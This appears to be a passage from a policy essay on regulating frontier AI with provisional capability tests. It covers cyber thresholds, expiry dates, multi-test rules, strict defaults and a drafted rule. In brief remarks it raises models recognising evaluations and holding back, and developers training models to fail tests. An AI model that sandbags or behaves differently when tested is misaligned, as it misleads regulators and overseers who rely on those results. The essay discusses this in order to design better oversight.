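| Automated AI research | How much work the developer has handed to AI, from its own records | An agreed measure of self-improvement | Regular disclosure |
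| Loss of control | How often a model misbehaves in tests that it may recognise | An accepted measure of the risk | Containment, monitoring and incident reports |

The Institute for Security and Technology says that even cyber and biological skills lack agreed evaluation methods. That is true of public methods, but hacking tests have a large advantage because software can often check whether an attack worked. Bisconti and Galisai doubt that any single score would be enough for manipulation, because the risk depends so much on the setting.

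The institute is right that OpenAI's proposal centres on two risks with no accepted measure, loss of control and self-improvement. A standard that covered only what tests measure well would leave them out. That is a reason to use other duties for those risks, but not to delay a cyber limit until somebody can measure loss of control.

### What waiting costs

When a court or regulator waits for a better test, the product usually stays on sale. Judge Miller made this point in his dissent about cars without airbags. Littlewood and Strigini raise the option of not deploying software that nobody can validate. The lack of a test is as much a reason to withhold the product as to delay the rule, so anyone who wants to delay only the rule needs a further argument, such as the models' value to their users.

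The cost depends on how many models are dangerous. Suppose settling a test takes about as long as EN 18286 took to reach the Official Journal, and developers release 40 models in that time, four of them dangerous. As in the earlier example, safeguards cost $20 million per model and prevent $500 million of harm from each dangerous one. A crude test catches three of the four dangerous models and wrongly flags 12 of the 36 harmless ones.

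| Policy | Cost of safeguards | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the settled test | $0 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Use the crude test | $300 million | $500 million | $800 million |
| Require safeguards on every model | $800 million | $0 | $800 million |

With these numbers, the crude test is far better than waiting, but no better than protecting every model without testing. Waiting beats the crude test only if fewer than about one model in 55 is dangerous. Nobody knows the true share, and it may differ a lot between cyber and biological risks.

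A crude test can do more harm than waiting if developers drop the safeguards from any model that passes. Suppose that without a rule, developers would have protected two of the four dangerous models anyway. The crude test catches three, so it still does better than waiting, because it leaves one dangerous model unprotected instead of two. A test that caught only one would do worse than waiting, because it would leave three unprotected.

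The wait may also be indefinite, because OpenAI's blueprint sets no date by which CAISI must be ready, and the centre has little money. Even without a public standard, according to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria that it has not specified. If that is accurate, a provisional public test would replace an unknown limit with one that developers can read and criticise.

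### Provisional tests with expiry dates

An expiry date forces someone to review a test before it is badly out of date. ARI's plan would end the whole federal scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the regulator would review the standards on a fixed cycle before then. If each test suite lasted 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, seven would become obsolete in those nine years, so each suite needs its own, much earlier expiry date.

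If the requirement lapses with the test on that date, developers gain from delaying the replacement, but if the old test stays in force, the date has no effect. A regulator may also struggle to update tests in time, because American agencies normally have to consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule. The Institute for Security and Technology defends this procedure as protection against influence from the companies, which usually know more about the technology than the regulator does.

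The FAA sets no fixed end date for processes based on DO-178B, an older software standard. A company may keep using them if they have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at least as critical as the new software, and have not changed significantly. This suits an industry that improves its products in small steps. But a new frontier model would often count as a significant change, and a test can have no known deficiencies because nobody has looked for them.

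### Several tests instead of one

A developer would find it harder to train a model to fail several different tests than to fail one. Bisconti and Galisai recommend families of tests combined with red-team attacks, rather than a single score. King would count a model as a frontier model if it scored high on any one of several benchmarks that the Commerce Department chooses and updates.

Suppose each of three tests catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated.

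| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 97% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 78% | 3% |

Software engineers once had similar hopes for having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote among them. If the teams made unrelated mistakes, the majority would almost always be right. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for any team to handle correctly.

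Several AI tests could all underestimate a model for the same reason. They might share a harness that limits the model, or the model might recognise each test and hold back. Three low scores would then be hardly better evidence than one. A committee should choose tests with different weaknesses, such as an automatic suite, a month of work by professional hackers and records from real use, even though their results are harder to combine in a formula.

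### Strict defaults for unclear results

A rule can also specify who bears the risk when a test is inconclusive. In the invented trial, a result from one laboratory was inconclusive if it fell between 51% and 69%. A strict default would require safeguards for every model with a result in that range.

Aviation has a precedent for such caution. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), since revised, told designers to assume that any single part could fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the aircraft could still fly on and land safely. Designers therefore didn't have to prove how likely the failure was.

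OpenAI's blueprint has the opposite default and lets the developer release the model without penalty if CAISI doesn't finish its evaluation by the legal deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this makes the requirement weakest when the evaluators are busiest, and proposes a limited extension instead. ARI would go further and have the developer stop development or deployment until any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate is settled.

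A strict default gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, since a clearer result could free them from a duty. But it also burdens harmless models, and a slow regulator could block a product without finding anything wrong with it. ARI limits emergency orders to 72 hours unless the government goes to court, but it doesn't appear to set a deadline for disputes about safeguards. That seems a mistake, because even a weak objection could stop a developer for months.

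### General processes with separate limits

Bisconti and Galisai propose a general standard with common duties, and limits set by each sector. Their scheme could be adapted to frontier models by having separate limits for each risk instead of each industry. A cyber committee could then change its limit every year without reopening the biology rules.

Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that, under this division, each authority may assume that another is handling a problem. For example, if a model helps an attacker shut down a laboratory's containment system, the cyber committee and the biologists might each leave the case to the other.

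Where nobody knows the right limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest staged release, in which a developer gradually gives the model to more users and watches for harm. This works well for finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If one customer in 100,000 attempts a serious attack each month, a first stage with 1,000 customers has only about a 1% chance of including an attempt in its first month. Staged release also fails for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor the users or withdraw the model.

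### A federal minimum for company frameworks

ARI's plan combines several of these ideas. It would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have used at least 10²⁶ operations on a frontier model. Each would publish a safety framework covering five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
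- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each area, the framework must explain how the developer tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, which results trigger a response, and when the developer notifies the government. These duties apply to models the developer uses only internally as well as to those it sells. The developer writes the framework, but a federal regulator sets the minimum requirements and raises them as better practice emerges.

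Government examiners would check both whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers might later help with the first check, but the government would still judge whether the frameworks are adequate. Passing an examination would give the developer no immunity or presumption in its favour, which answers the worry that a pass shields an unsafe product.

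Under the plan, a regulator would still have to judge tests. There is little evidence linking test scores to harm, which makes it hard to decide whether a developer's biology tests are sufficient, just as it makes it hard to license a verifier. The regulator can demand reasons and reject a framework that is clearly worse than those of the developer's competitors, but all five developers could have missed the same risk.

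The rule that the minimum can never fall could also preserve mistakes. ARI would allow looser technical requirements if advances in safety mean that the public keeps the same margin of protection, and showing that would take a reliable measurement. Suppose the regulator removes the 16% of tasks that are impossible in the earlier example. Raising the limit from 60% to 71% would then leave the margin unchanged, but it would look to most people as though the regulator had given in to the industry.

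### The 60% limit as a provisional rule

The invented requirement forbade the release of a model that completes more than 60% of a cyber suite until named safeguards are in place. A provisional version, also invented, might read:

> Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the developer must put the named safeguards in place, unless the model has passed the current cyber test. A model passes if it scores below 52% on average in two laboratories that the regulator chooses, each of which runs version 1 of the suite four times under the published procedure. A missing or disputed result does not count as a pass, and the regulator must settle any dispute within 30 days. The regulator may still require the safeguards if other evidence shows that the model can carry out a serious attack. A pass does not reduce the developer's liability or its other duties. Version 1 and the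 52% mark expire after 12 months, and no new model can pass until the regulator adopts a replacement. The regulator must publish its reasons for the mark, the safeguards and the expiry date.

| | Original | Provisional |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Release without safeguards, unless the score is too high | Safeguards, unless the score is low enough |
| Who runs the test | Not specified | Two laboratories that the regulator chooses |
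| Unclear or missing result | Not specified | Safeguards apply |
| Other evidence of danger | Ignored | Can override a pass |
| Legal protection from a pass | Not specified | None |
| Duration of the test | Unlimited | 12 months |
| Reason | Absent | Published |

The limit on the model's true score is still 60%. The mark is set at 52% to allow for disagreement between laboratories, based on the figures from the invented trial. If one laboratory gets 52% and the other 66%, the average is 59% and the safeguards apply. Under the original wording, the developer and the regulator could each have claimed to be right.

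The drawback is that some harmless models get safeguards they don't need. A model with a true score of 50% would test above the 52% mark about three times in ten. The unnecessary safeguards would cost its developer $20 million each time. That gives the developer a good reason to help improve the procedure, because closer agreement between laboratories would let the regulator raise the mark.

The expiry clause is the most likely to cause trouble. Developers might rush releases in the last weeks before an easy test expires, and the regulator might adopt a poor replacement to avoid imposing safeguards on every new model. It would partly help to start work on version 2 the day version 1 takes effect, and to run both on the same models for version 1's final three months.
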